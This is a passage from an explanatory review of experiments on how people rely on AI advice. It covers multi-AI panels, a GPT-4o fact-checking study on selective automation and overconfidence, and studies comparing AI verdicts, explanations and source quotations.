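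Resisting advice when one feels sure is reasonable only if people are right more often when they are more confident. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. In a preliminary test, students reported an average confidence of 64 out of 100 but were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

*Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, found that participants who overestimated how well they had done tended to rely on the AI too little. A tutorial showing that the AI could be wrong helped these participants judge themselves and the AI better, but it could harm people who had underrated themselves. A remedy for overconfidence may therefore need to identify who is overconfident. The fact-checking experiment in the next section measures overconfidence separately from people's response to the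 AI.

*Why not both?* (2023) discusses how self-confidence can also distort measures of reliance based on how often people agree with a model or switch to its answer. A knowledgeable participant will match an accurate model more often than one who guesses, even without seeing the model's answers. A researcher who compared only their final agreement with the model might conclude that the knowledgeable participant relied on it more.

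### Several AI advisers

People can now ask several AI systems the same question and judge each by whether the others agree with it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested the effect in an online experiment with 348 people, conducted in Japanese. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or the outcome of speed dates. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs with written reasons, and answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right on exactly 70% of the 50 cases.

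On two of the tasks, participants gave better final answers with three AIs than with one. On the income task, accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Whether the AIs agreed with each other had the clearest effects. The table covers panels of three and cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Panel wrong: kept a correct answer (unanimous / split) | Panel right: switched to it (unanimous / split) |
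|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
| Speed dating | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

Unanimous panels were more persuasive whether they were right or wrong. Some extra trust was justified. If three AIs that were each 70% accurate made independent errors, their unanimous answer would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 70% for a two-to-one majority. But if they always made the same errors, their unanimous answer would be right only 70% of the time. These models had learned from the same 500 cases, so they fell somewhere between these extremes, and participants had no direct way to tell where.

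Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing dissenting opinions, because even one dissenter in a panel of five AIs reduced the pressure to conform on two of the tasks. But conforming less did not always improve decisions. On the reoffending task, participants who initially disagreed with the panel ended up right 67% of the time when it was unanimous but only 37% when one AI dissented. A dissenter helps when the majority is wrong, but participants couldn't tell when it was.

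People may also get advice from AIs with different owners. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the 69 participants sometimes saw forecasts labelled as coming from a company's AI and from a personal assistant, all written in advance by the researchers. When participants saw only the company AI's forecast, the fitted weights were 0.65 on that forecast and 0.35 on their own. With both AIs, the weights were 0.37 on the company AI's forecast, 0.28 on the personal AI's and 0.35 on the participants' own. Adding the personal AI seems to have reduced the weight participants gave the company AI but not the weight they gave themselves. The forecasting tasks differed between the two conditions, however, so the identical 0.35 weights may be partly luck. Older research on human advisers similarly found that people gave other opinions about the same total weight however many there were.

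*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* provides no firm evidence that participants preferred either AI. When participants saw only one of them, the company AI had the higher fitted weight, but the uncertainty is large. The paper's other method, which averages how far each participant moved towards the advice, gives the opposite order.

People might reasonably trust a personal AI more if they think it has information about them that the company's AI lacks. In the paper's theoretical part, a person who considers both AIs as precise as their own prior view gives each of the three a weight of one third. If the person then comes to believe that half of the uncertainty concerns facts about themselves that only the personal AI can use, they should raise its weight to 45% and lower the company AI's to 18%. This is the right response only if the belief is true, and an assistant with access to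 someone's history may not have used it for the forecast.

Twenty of the 69 participants never saw the personal AI's advice when they had to make an effort to get it, and three saw it every time. In ten rounds, they could reveal the advice by typing a short code within a few seconds. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with four-character codes and 25% of rounds with ten-character codes. The longer codes came later and with different tasks, so the code's length may not explain the whole drop. Some participants also tried to get the advice and failed, so missing advice is not always a sign of distrust.

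### When people ignore or follow a model

People tend to ignore a model when:

- they have seen it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the alternative (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey);
- it disagrees with them where they feel sure and they have no other evidence of its accuracy (Lu and Yin);
- they forecast professionally (Logg, Minson and Moore) or overrate their own performance (*Knowing About Knowing*);
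- getting its advice takes effort (*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*).

People tend to follow a model when:

- they are unsure of their own answer, or have learned that the model was right before (Jones and colleagues);
- it argues its case and nobody tells them the right answers, even if it has always been wrong (Jones and colleagues);
- other models give the same answer (Tsuchiya and Baba).

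In theory, they may also alternate between the two indefinitely if they learn the truth only in cases where they act (de Véricourt and Gurkan).

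## A fact-checking experiment in which people can search for evidence

Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the AI's prediction and then chose how much evidence to look up, whereas in the experiments on house prices and sales forecasts, researchers decided which facts to give participants. Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring, who had also worked on the radiology study, ran the fact-checking experiment with the economist Alexander Wolitzky. They collected the data in 2024 and revised their analysis in August 2026.

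### How the experiment worked

The statements came from FEVEROUS, a public database of claims about the contents of Wikipedia. One set of annotators wrote the claims from highlighted passages and tables, and another set marked each claim true or false. The researchers removed claims with language errors, too little evidence or facts that change over time, such as a person's age. That left 41,969 statements.

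The AI was GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and scored the statement by the probability it gave to "true" compared with "false". To calibrate these scores, they sorted the statements into 200 groups by score and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group.

Participants were US adults from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They read in the instructions that the AI was calibrated and answered questions to check that they had understood this. They could use any outside source before entering their own probability that a statement was true, and an answer above 50% counted as "true". They learned the right answer before moving on to the next statement. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities gave them a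 better chance of winning $20.

In stage 1, in July 2024, 1,501 participants made 45,030 judgements, always with the AI's exact probability on screen. They reported using an outside source for 64% of the statements and spent an average of 47 seconds per statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had followed the AI on every statement, so searching seems to have improved their accuracy very little on average. But they did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others.

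### Which cases to automate

To find out where people do better than the AI, Agarwal and colleagues estimated *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI's stated probability of "true" is *x*. Because the AI is calibrated, its accuracy at that probability is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. At a probability of 80% or 20%, for example, it is right 80% of the time.

These are some of the values they estimated in stage 1:

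| AI's probability of "true" | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of people who see the probability, *V*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and better when it was in between. At 50%, the AI's prediction was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time because of what they knew or looked up.

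When the AI was confident, people did worse than it did because they overruled it in cases where they were wrong more often than right. Missing information and low effort can't explain the gap, because people could have matched the AI's accuracy by following it without doing any research.

If accuracy is all that matters, a designer should let the AI decide wherever max(*x*, 1 − *x*) is larger than *V*(*x*), and let people decide the rest. This is selective automation, and researchers at Google DeepMind have also tested a version of it. The accuracy of the whole system is then

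average over all statements of max{*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}

A designer can also use *V*(*x*) to decide whether to show people the exact probability or hide confident predictions so that people keep searching. Suppose half of the statements have a predicted probability of 24% and half have 81%. People are right 73% of the time when they see 24% and 79% of the time when they see 81%, or 76% on average. If they saw the average probability of 52.5% for every statement instead, *V*(*x*) implies that they would be right only about 63% of the time.

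Hiding predictions in this way never helps if *V*(*x*) is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never falls below it. The stage 1 estimates were consistent with a convex curve. If confident predictions had discouraged people strongly enough from searching, the curve could have been non-convex, and hiding some predictions could have improved accuracy.

### Five ways to divide the work

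The calculation for hidden predictions assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. If so, how the designer words the prediction and which statements share the same figure should not affect accuracy. Stage 1 could not fully test this assumption, because participants always saw the exact prediction.

In stage 2 of the experiment in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) used *V*(*x*) to predict the accuracy of five policies and then tested them on new participants. They registered the policies and their cut-offs in August 2024, so they could not adjust them after seeing the results. In September, 2,000 people each judged eight statements under each policy, in random order.

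| Policy | Which statements people decide | What they see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | Only that 65% of statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People with predictions | All | The AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People with a simplified prediction | All | 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Selective automation without predictions | Those the AI puts at 40% to 67% | Only that 57% of these are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
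| Selective automation with predictions | Those the AI puts at 33% to 69% | The AI's exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

When people decided every statement, seeing the AI's predictions improved their accuracy by about 3.5 points. People with the predictions were still a point less accurate than the AI alone, so there was augmentation but not complementarity. Showing people three simplified probabilities helped about as much as showing them exact ones.

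Selective automation with predictions was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. People helped only by deciding the cases on which the AI had low confidence. Showing them predictions for those cases added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

Predictions added so little because the AI was already deciding the cases where its predictions were confident enough that they could have changed people's minds. The remaining predictions were all close to 50%, and someone who learns that the AI puts a statement at 50% instead of 57% has almost no reason to change their answer.

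Selective automation also saved a lot of time. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided every statement with predictions. Under selective automation, they spent an average of 20 seconds with predictions and 16 seconds without them, counting automated statements as zero seconds.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that asking people for their opinion on every statement and combining it with the AI's in the ideal way would have given 75.3% accuracy. Selective automation came within half a percentage point of that, so the extra opinions would have added very little. We can't tell from this estimate how accurate people might have been if they had searched more carefully.

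The best policy for the radiologists also mostly avoided showing them AI predictions, but it did so because uncertain predictions made their decisions worse. In the fact-checking experiment, uncertain predictions made almost no difference to people's decisions.

One reason may be that the fact-checkers' evidence overlapped less with the AI's. GPT-4o relied on what it had learned in training, while participants could search the web. The correlation between the AI's probabilities and those of people who had not seen the AI's was only 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones. Treating the two as independent was therefore nearly correct, so double counting could do little harm.

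### Where the predictions missed

The stage 1 results correctly predicted which policies would differ clearly and which would be almost equal. But they implied that showing predictions to people who decide every statement would improve accuracy by 6.2 points. The actual improvement was about 3.5 points, so an organisation that must leave every decision to people would have overestimated the benefit by relying on these results.

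Most of this error arose because people without predictions did better than expected. They knew only that 65% of all statements were true, so the researchers predicted their accuracy from *V*(65%). That value comes from statements on which the AI was unsure, but they also judged statements on which it would have been confident, and those were slightly easier for people too. People who saw exact predictions were also 1.2 points less accurate in stage 2 than in stage 1, perhaps because they had to judge more statements.

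The test is also weak evidence about other tasks. Participants saw politically neutral claims whose answers were on Wikipedia, and they learned the right answer after each one. Professional fact-checkers often work on disputed claims and get no such feedback.

### Overconfidence or AI neglect

People who too often overrule a confident AI may be underrating the AI or overrating their own evidence. The fact-checkers' answers point to the second explanation, since 29% of the statements they rated 0% likely to be true were true, and 16% of those they rated 100% likely to be true were false. This overconfidence was greatest among people who had not used outside sources.

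To measure the two errors separately, Agarwal and colleagues had to estimate how strong each participant's own evidence was. They first checked how often people were right when they judged statements without predictions. If the statements these people rated 90% likely to be true were true only 75% of the time, the researchers would treat a 90% rating as evidence of a 75% chance that the statement was true.

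Next, the researchers estimated what evidence people who saw predictions had probably found, based on how long they spent and whether they searched. They then matched this evidence with people's answers by rank, assuming that among people who saw the same AI probability, those with stronger evidence for "true" gave higher answers. This let the researchers compare how people combined evidence of a given strength with the AI's prediction and how a Bayesian would combine them.

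If participants had given their own evidence the right weight but kept responding to the AI as they did, their accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points. Correcting AI neglect alone would have added only 0.1 points. A Bayesian with the same evidence would have been 2.2 points more accurate than participants, so overconfidence in their own evidence accounts for most of the accuracy they lost through poor reasoning.

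These estimates are less certain than the results for the five policies, because the researchers did not register this analysis in advance and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. The split also depends on the method. When the researchers fitted Grether's equation to the same data, they found a weight of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on people's own evidence. Raising the weight on the AI to 1 would close a quarter of the gap between the two, which suggests that AI neglect might matter more than the 0.1 points imply.

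The radiologists' weights were 0.26 and 0.88. The table adds the fact-checkers' weights to the earlier example of a person who starts at 70%:

| AI's probability | Bayesian ends at | Person with the radiologists' weights ends at | Person with the fact-checkers' weights ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 75% | 92% |
| 20% | 37% | 60% | 56% |

When the AI's probability is 20%, someone with either group's weights fails to switch to "false". Someone with the radiologists' weights responds too little to the AI. Someone with the fact-checkers' weights responds strongly to the AI, but treats their own evidence as if it supported 80% instead of 70%.

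Both groups give the AI less weight than their own evidence, which is automation neglect. Only the fact-checkers are also overconfident, because they give their own evidence a weight above 1. A researcher who looked only for automation neglect would conclude that the two groups make the same mistake, although they may need different remedies.

The two sets of weights are not fully comparable. The researchers corrected the fact-checkers' unaided probabilities for poor calibration, but the radiologists' weights are based on uncorrected probabilities, which can hide overconfidence. If a radiologist reports 90% both with and without the AI when the evidence supports only 75%, comparing the two reports doesn't reveal the error. However, Agarwal and colleagues report that their results for the radiologists hold with calibrated probabilities, so the difference in calibration probably doesn't explain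 the whole contrast.

The fact-checking researchers suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is plausible, but the two groups also did different tasks with different AIs, and nobody has tested both groups on the same task.

If overconfidence is the main problem, telling people more about the AI's accuracy may not help much. The fact-checkers already knew that its probabilities were calibrated. They also saw the right answer after every statement, but their accuracy barely improved over 30 or 40 statements. The researchers did not test training that shows people how often they are wrong when they feel certain.

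Another possible remedy is to exaggerate the AI's predictions so that people give them enough weight. For example, the screen could show 100% whenever the AI's probability is at least 75%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this policy would give 74.7% accuracy if people took the exaggerated figures at face value. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for showing the AI's actual probabilities, because people could no longer distinguish a 75% prediction from a 99% one.

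### How much less people searched

Predictions also reduced how much people checked for themselves. When people judged every statement, they used outside sources for 69% of statements without predictions and 63% with them, a relative drop of 9%. They clicked the search link for 42% of statements without predictions and 37% with them, a relative drop of 11%. They also spent about 8% less time when they had predictions.

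The reduction was largest when the AI was confident. The table compares people who saw predictions with people who judged similar statements without them. The last column shows how often people's own evidence alone would have led to the right answer.

| AI's probability | Change in use of outside sources | Change in time per statement | Change in accuracy of people's own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
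| Below 25% | −7.4 points | −4.4 seconds | −2.7 points |
| 25% to 75% | −2.9 points | −1.0 seconds | +0.2 points |
| Above 75% | −10.6 points | −7.0 seconds | −0.3 points |
| All statements | −6.4 points | −3.7 seconds | −0.1 points |

On average, the evidence people found themselves was almost as good as before. It was noticeably worse only when the AI was confident that a statement was false, and even that drop was barely distinguishable from chance. People reduced their searching mostly when the AI was confident, which is sensible if they then follow its prediction, but they often searched less and still overruled it.

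The estimate may miss some of the loss because the researchers could measure only time, clicks and reported use of sources. If people spent the same time on a page but read it less carefully after seeing a prediction, they would have gathered worse evidence without any change in these measures.

When AI predictions lead people to put in less effort, the effect can be more harmful in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their results with a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI predictions reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%. The recruiters were more accurate with a less precise AI.

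Theory suggests that true-or-false questions are a favourable case for AI predictions. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) consider a perfect Bayesian reasoner who sees an AI's signal and then decides how much effort to put into checking. They prove that if there are only two possible states of the world, the signal can never make this person's decisions worse on average. With three or more states, it can make them worse, although the person still benefits overall once the saved effort is counted.

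They give the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment helps severely ill patients a lot and low-risk patients a little, but it harms patients with a condition that makes it unsafe. Without the AI, the doctor orders tests before deciding. The AI's signal can make the doctor confident enough to skip the tests, even though they would have led to better decisions on average. With only two states, all evidence bears on the same question, so a signal cannot shift attention from one distinction to another.

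The proof assumes that people can check as much or as little as they like, and that the effort depends on how much uncertainty the checking removes. It does not cover all-or-nothing choices, such as when the fact-checker in the earlier example had to either read for a full minute or accept the AI's 80%. The proof also assumes that people reason as Bayesians, but the participants were overconfident and so did not. It therefore could not have guaranteed that crowd-out would do so little harm in this experiment.

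### What a stronger model would change

GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They asked it for the probability that each of 5,000 statements was true and calibrated its answers. They assumed that people would respond to each probability as the stage 1 participants had in 2024, so they recruited no new participants and used the same *V*(*x*) to calculate each policy's accuracy.

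| AI | AI alone | People decide every case with its predictions | Best policy | Share of cases people decide under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, people would still decide roughly one case in seven under the best policy, but their decisions would improve accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of those cases are close to the cut-offs of 33% and 69%, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. An organisation that had to pay people to do this might reasonably decide the gain wasn't worth the cost.

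Leaving every decision to people would make accuracy 3.4 points lower than the AI's alone. People would be more accurate with GPT-5.6 Sol than they were with GPT-4o, but there would also be more correct predictions that they could mistakenly overrule. A better AI can therefore increase augmentation while making complementarity harder.

The projection assumes that *V*(*x*) also works for GPT-5.6 Sol, which stage 2 did not test. Stage 2 showed only that *V*(*x*) works fairly well when designers present the same AI's predictions differently. When GPT-4o gave a statement 50%, it had not searched the web, so a participant's search could often settle the question. If GPT-5.6 Sol still gives 50% after searching, the evidence is probably hard to find or ambiguous. People would then probably be right less than 62% of the time, and the best policy would leave even fewer cases to them.

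People might also overrule the newer model less often if they knew that it had already searched the web, which would raise the 83.0%. But they might search less themselves, and the 2024 data can't show which effect would be larger.

Errors in the database make GPT-5.6 Sol look less accurate than it is. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements where its answer differed from the database's. The database's answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them, and the model was wrong on the other eight. If the same proportion held for all of the model's apparent errors, it would be clearly wrong on about 5% of statements instead of 13.6%. A sample of 20 is too small for a precise estimate, but it suggests that the database is no longer a good measure of the best models' accuracy.

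The way the researchers asked for predictions probably also made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse. They could not get word probabilities from it, as they had from GPT-4o, so they asked it to state a number, which it often seemed to round. When they asked GPT-4o for a number in the same way, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have found some of the database's answers online, which would have made it look better, but it often disagreed with the database, which suggests that this did not happen often.

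Agarwal and colleagues did not plan this projection in advance. In July 2024, they planned to simulate only less capable AIs. The projection is best read as an estimate of what would happen if people kept behaving as they did in 2024. A new experiment with a current model could test it directly.

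## Experiments comparing verdicts, explanations and evidence

A bare probability, like the one Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers saw, gives people nothing to check. Many AI tools now show more. A chatbot checking a statement may give a verdict (such as "false"), an explanation of how it reached the verdict, and evidence such as quotations from web pages. The AI writes the verdict and the explanation and usually chooses which evidence to show, but the evidence itself comes from elsewhere. Researchers can vary which of these parts people see to find out which ones help them catch the AI's mistakes.

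### Explanations that people can check

By 2023, researchers had run many experiments on whether AI explanations improve decisions, with mixed results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposed that the results were mixed because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

In their main example, an AI predicts that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can believe the prediction, ignore it or solve the maze from scratch. If the AI also draws its route, the person can trace the line to see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route.

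Someone who can always tell whether the AI is right has to solve only the cases it gets wrong. In the earlier example, where the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, a person with this ability would reach the 94% ceiling. Fok and Weld calculate that even an AI that is right 10% of the time would raise such a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%.

Most explanations are harder to check than a route through a maze. The kind that researchers had tested most often shows which inputs influenced the AI, for example by highlighting words in a film review. The highlighted praise may be why the AI called the review positive, but the reviewer may still conclude that the film was terrible. Highlighting works much better when someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia settles it. Fok and Weld therefore think that, for a single decision, it matters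 more whether an explanation lets people check the answer than whether it accurately describes the AI's reasoning.

Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier comparisons to support their argument. In 24 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer. People with AI failed to achieve complementarity in 21 of these. In the other three they achieved it, but they also did so without explanations, when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five comparisons where people could verify the answer, they achieved complementarity. The pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. The tasks also differed, since people can look up the answer to a trivia question but not whether a defendant will reoffend.

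Checking an AI's evidence can also leave the right answer uncertain. If the AI's route runs through a wall, the person learns that this route fails, but not whether another route leads out of the maze. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them doesn't show that the others are further away. An AI can give a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who rejects the answer because of the reason will be wrong.

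### When checking is worth the effort

People who can check an answer may still decide not to. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

Suppose a fact-checker earns 35 cents for each correct answer, as in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, and the AI is right 80% of the time. A check that always reveals the truth raises their expected earnings by 20% of 35 cents, or 7 cents. If they value their time at $9 an hour, a minute of reading costs 15 cents, so they should accept the AI's answer without checking. If the screen shows the crucial passage and checking takes 20 seconds, it costs 5 cents and is worth doing. When the AI is right only half the time, the check is worth 17.5 cents, enough to justify the full minute. This fits the finding that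 fact-checkers searched less when the AI was confident.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. An early version of their first study (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) had 340 participants and varied the difficulty of the mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI for difficult mazes but not for easier ones, which people could solve themselves with little effort. The full paper reports five studies with 731 participants, which also varied how hard the explanation was to follow and how much participants were paid for a correct answer. People over-relied less when the explanation was simpler than the task and when the reward was larger, according to *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

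Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in some earlier experiments because they did not make checking easy enough. Their maze task is a favourable test of this idea because anyone can fully check a drawn route without special knowledge.

Some over-reliance is also sensible if checking takes a lot of time or effort. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is the best policy for this person, but under the usual definition it counts as over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would prefer researchers to ask whether the person relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right, given what the person knew at the time.

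A later experiment suggests that making AI suggestions easy to check isn't always enough to prevent over-reliance. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct mistakes in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, though the effect depended on the difficulty of the task and on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Partial explanations make checking take longer, but they may help because they leave some of the work to readers, which makes them start thinking about the problem.

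### Explanations compared with source passages

Language models can write fluent explanations even for wrong answers. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how this affects fact-checking. In the study, 80 people judged claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Some participants read ten passages from Wikipedia. Others read a verdict and explanation from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which had used the same passages and was right about 78% of the claims.

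Participants were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was also much quicker to use, at about one minute per claim compared with two and a half for the passages. But the similar averages conceal a large difference:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
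| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Adding the passages didn't clearly solve this problem, even though people given both spent as long on each claim as those given only the passages. However, with 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

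Reading arguments for both sides made people less likely to accept ChatGPT's errors, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right, because ChatGPT could often argue convincingly for the wrong side. For example, it supported a false claim about a baseball manager's place in the record books by making up a ranking.

Participants who resisted a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then listed facts that made it true. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment in which Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People over-relied less when the answer came with sources or when an incorrect explanation contained inconsistencies. If a newer model contradicted itself less often, readers would lose one of the few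 clues they have that an explanation is wrong.

In some settings, AI fact checks don't help on average. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Half said whether they believed each headline, and half said whether they would share it. For the group asked about belief, the researchers measured how much more often people believed true headlines than false ones. Fact checks written by people increased this difference by 18 percentage points. Fact checks from ChatGPT reduced it by 4.5 points, which could have been due to chance.

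ChatGPT recognised 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. It called four of the true ones false and was unsure about the rest. Belief in those four fell by 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9 points, possibly because some readers took uncertainty as partial support. ChatGPT answered from memory, which is a poor way to check news, and was right about only 21 of the 40 headlines, so the comparison with human fact checks does not show that people distrust AI.

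*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) confirms the main difference that Si and colleagues found. Participants checked details that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the details with plausible errors. One group had the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read a language model's explanation. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with explanations accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer errors.

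Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected instead. Their result therefore applies best to explanations that argue for a given conclusion. A model that reviewed the article honestly might have exposed more of the errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes directly measuring whether models' justifications help readers separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

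### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

In these experiments, people judged every case, including many on which the AI was almost certainly right. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead studied what to show people on only the cases where the AI needs human help. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. One example they give is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about green lakes. Three trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

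The AI fact-checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for this job. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict, and it was fairly well calibrated.

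In the first round, 475 people from Prolific checked the sentences without the AI, but they could search online. On average, they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. Majority votes among several people were right 80.6% of the time.

The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy was 89.3% when the AI decided the other 1,638 sentences and people decided these 280. This selective automation, as in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, was more accurate than either the AI or the people alone.

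The possible gain from this arrangement is limited. Judging from the overall figures, the AI was right on about 92.4% of the sentences it kept. Even if people made no mistakes on the other 280, overall accuracy would reach only about 93.5%. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on those 280 raises overall accuracy by about 0.15 points.

### What to show on the uncertain cases

For the second round, Jain and colleagues divided new and returning raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help from the AI. The others saw different parts of its output, from search results alone to the full set of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and does not appear in the paper.

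| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters missed many errors they would have caught without help. On sentences where the AI was wrong about 40% of the time, these losses offset most of the gains.

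Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with either its reasoning or its confidence, but showed no significant over-reliance when they saw the verdict alone. The result for confidence is a little surprising, because a stated confidence of 55% should have made raters more careful.

One possible explanation is that raters counted the same evidence twice, since the AI based its verdict on quotations they could also read. Jain and colleagues did not test this. They point out that the AI's reasoning is more likely to be wrong when the AI is unsure, so those are the worst cases in which to show raters that reasoning.

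Jain and colleagues also showed some raters both an output arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it was not. Their accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of all the groups, though not significantly below that of unaided raters. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it. Raters given search results without selected quotations also did about as well as unaided raters, with 68.7% accuracy. So the AI's selection of relevant lines seems to have mattered.

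The evidence for harm from reasoning and verdicts is stronger than the evidence for a benefit from quotations. The harm on sentences that the AI misjudged has a p-value below 0.001. The increase from 67.3% to 73.3% with quotations has a p-value of 0.023, but it was the best of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and one of nine can easily look good by chance. Raters with quotations also did not do significantly better than most of the other assisted groups.

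Every form of help slowed raters down, and the forms that included evidence were among those that slowed them most. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters were following the links and reading the pages. If so, the quotations worked by leading raters to check more, the opposite of effort crowd-out.

The researchers also tested whether money would reduce over-reliance, as it had in the maze studies. They offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being right at least 80% of the time. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI had misjudged rose from 61% to 67%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied as much as before. This counts against the view that people over-rely because checking isn't worth the effort. Perhaps these raters believed they had already checked, since the AI's reasoning cited sources for each claim. Mistakes are easier to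 notice in a maze, where people can see a wall across the route.

### How much of the 91.3% is due to evidence

Jain and colleagues' whole system scored highest, at 91.3%, when people with search results and quotations decided the uncertain sentences. They compare this with 89.3% for unaided people. The two-point difference is statistically significant, but the two groups of raters were not alike.

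The 89.3% comes from the first round, and the 91.3% from an extra round after the ten-group experiment. The extra round was open to everyone who had already taken part, so many of its raters may have had practice as well as evidence. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain their high accuracy. The majority verdict of these raters was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, 13 points above the majority verdict in the first round. In the ten-group experiment, where the groups worked at the same time, evidence raised the accuracy of individual raters by only six points.

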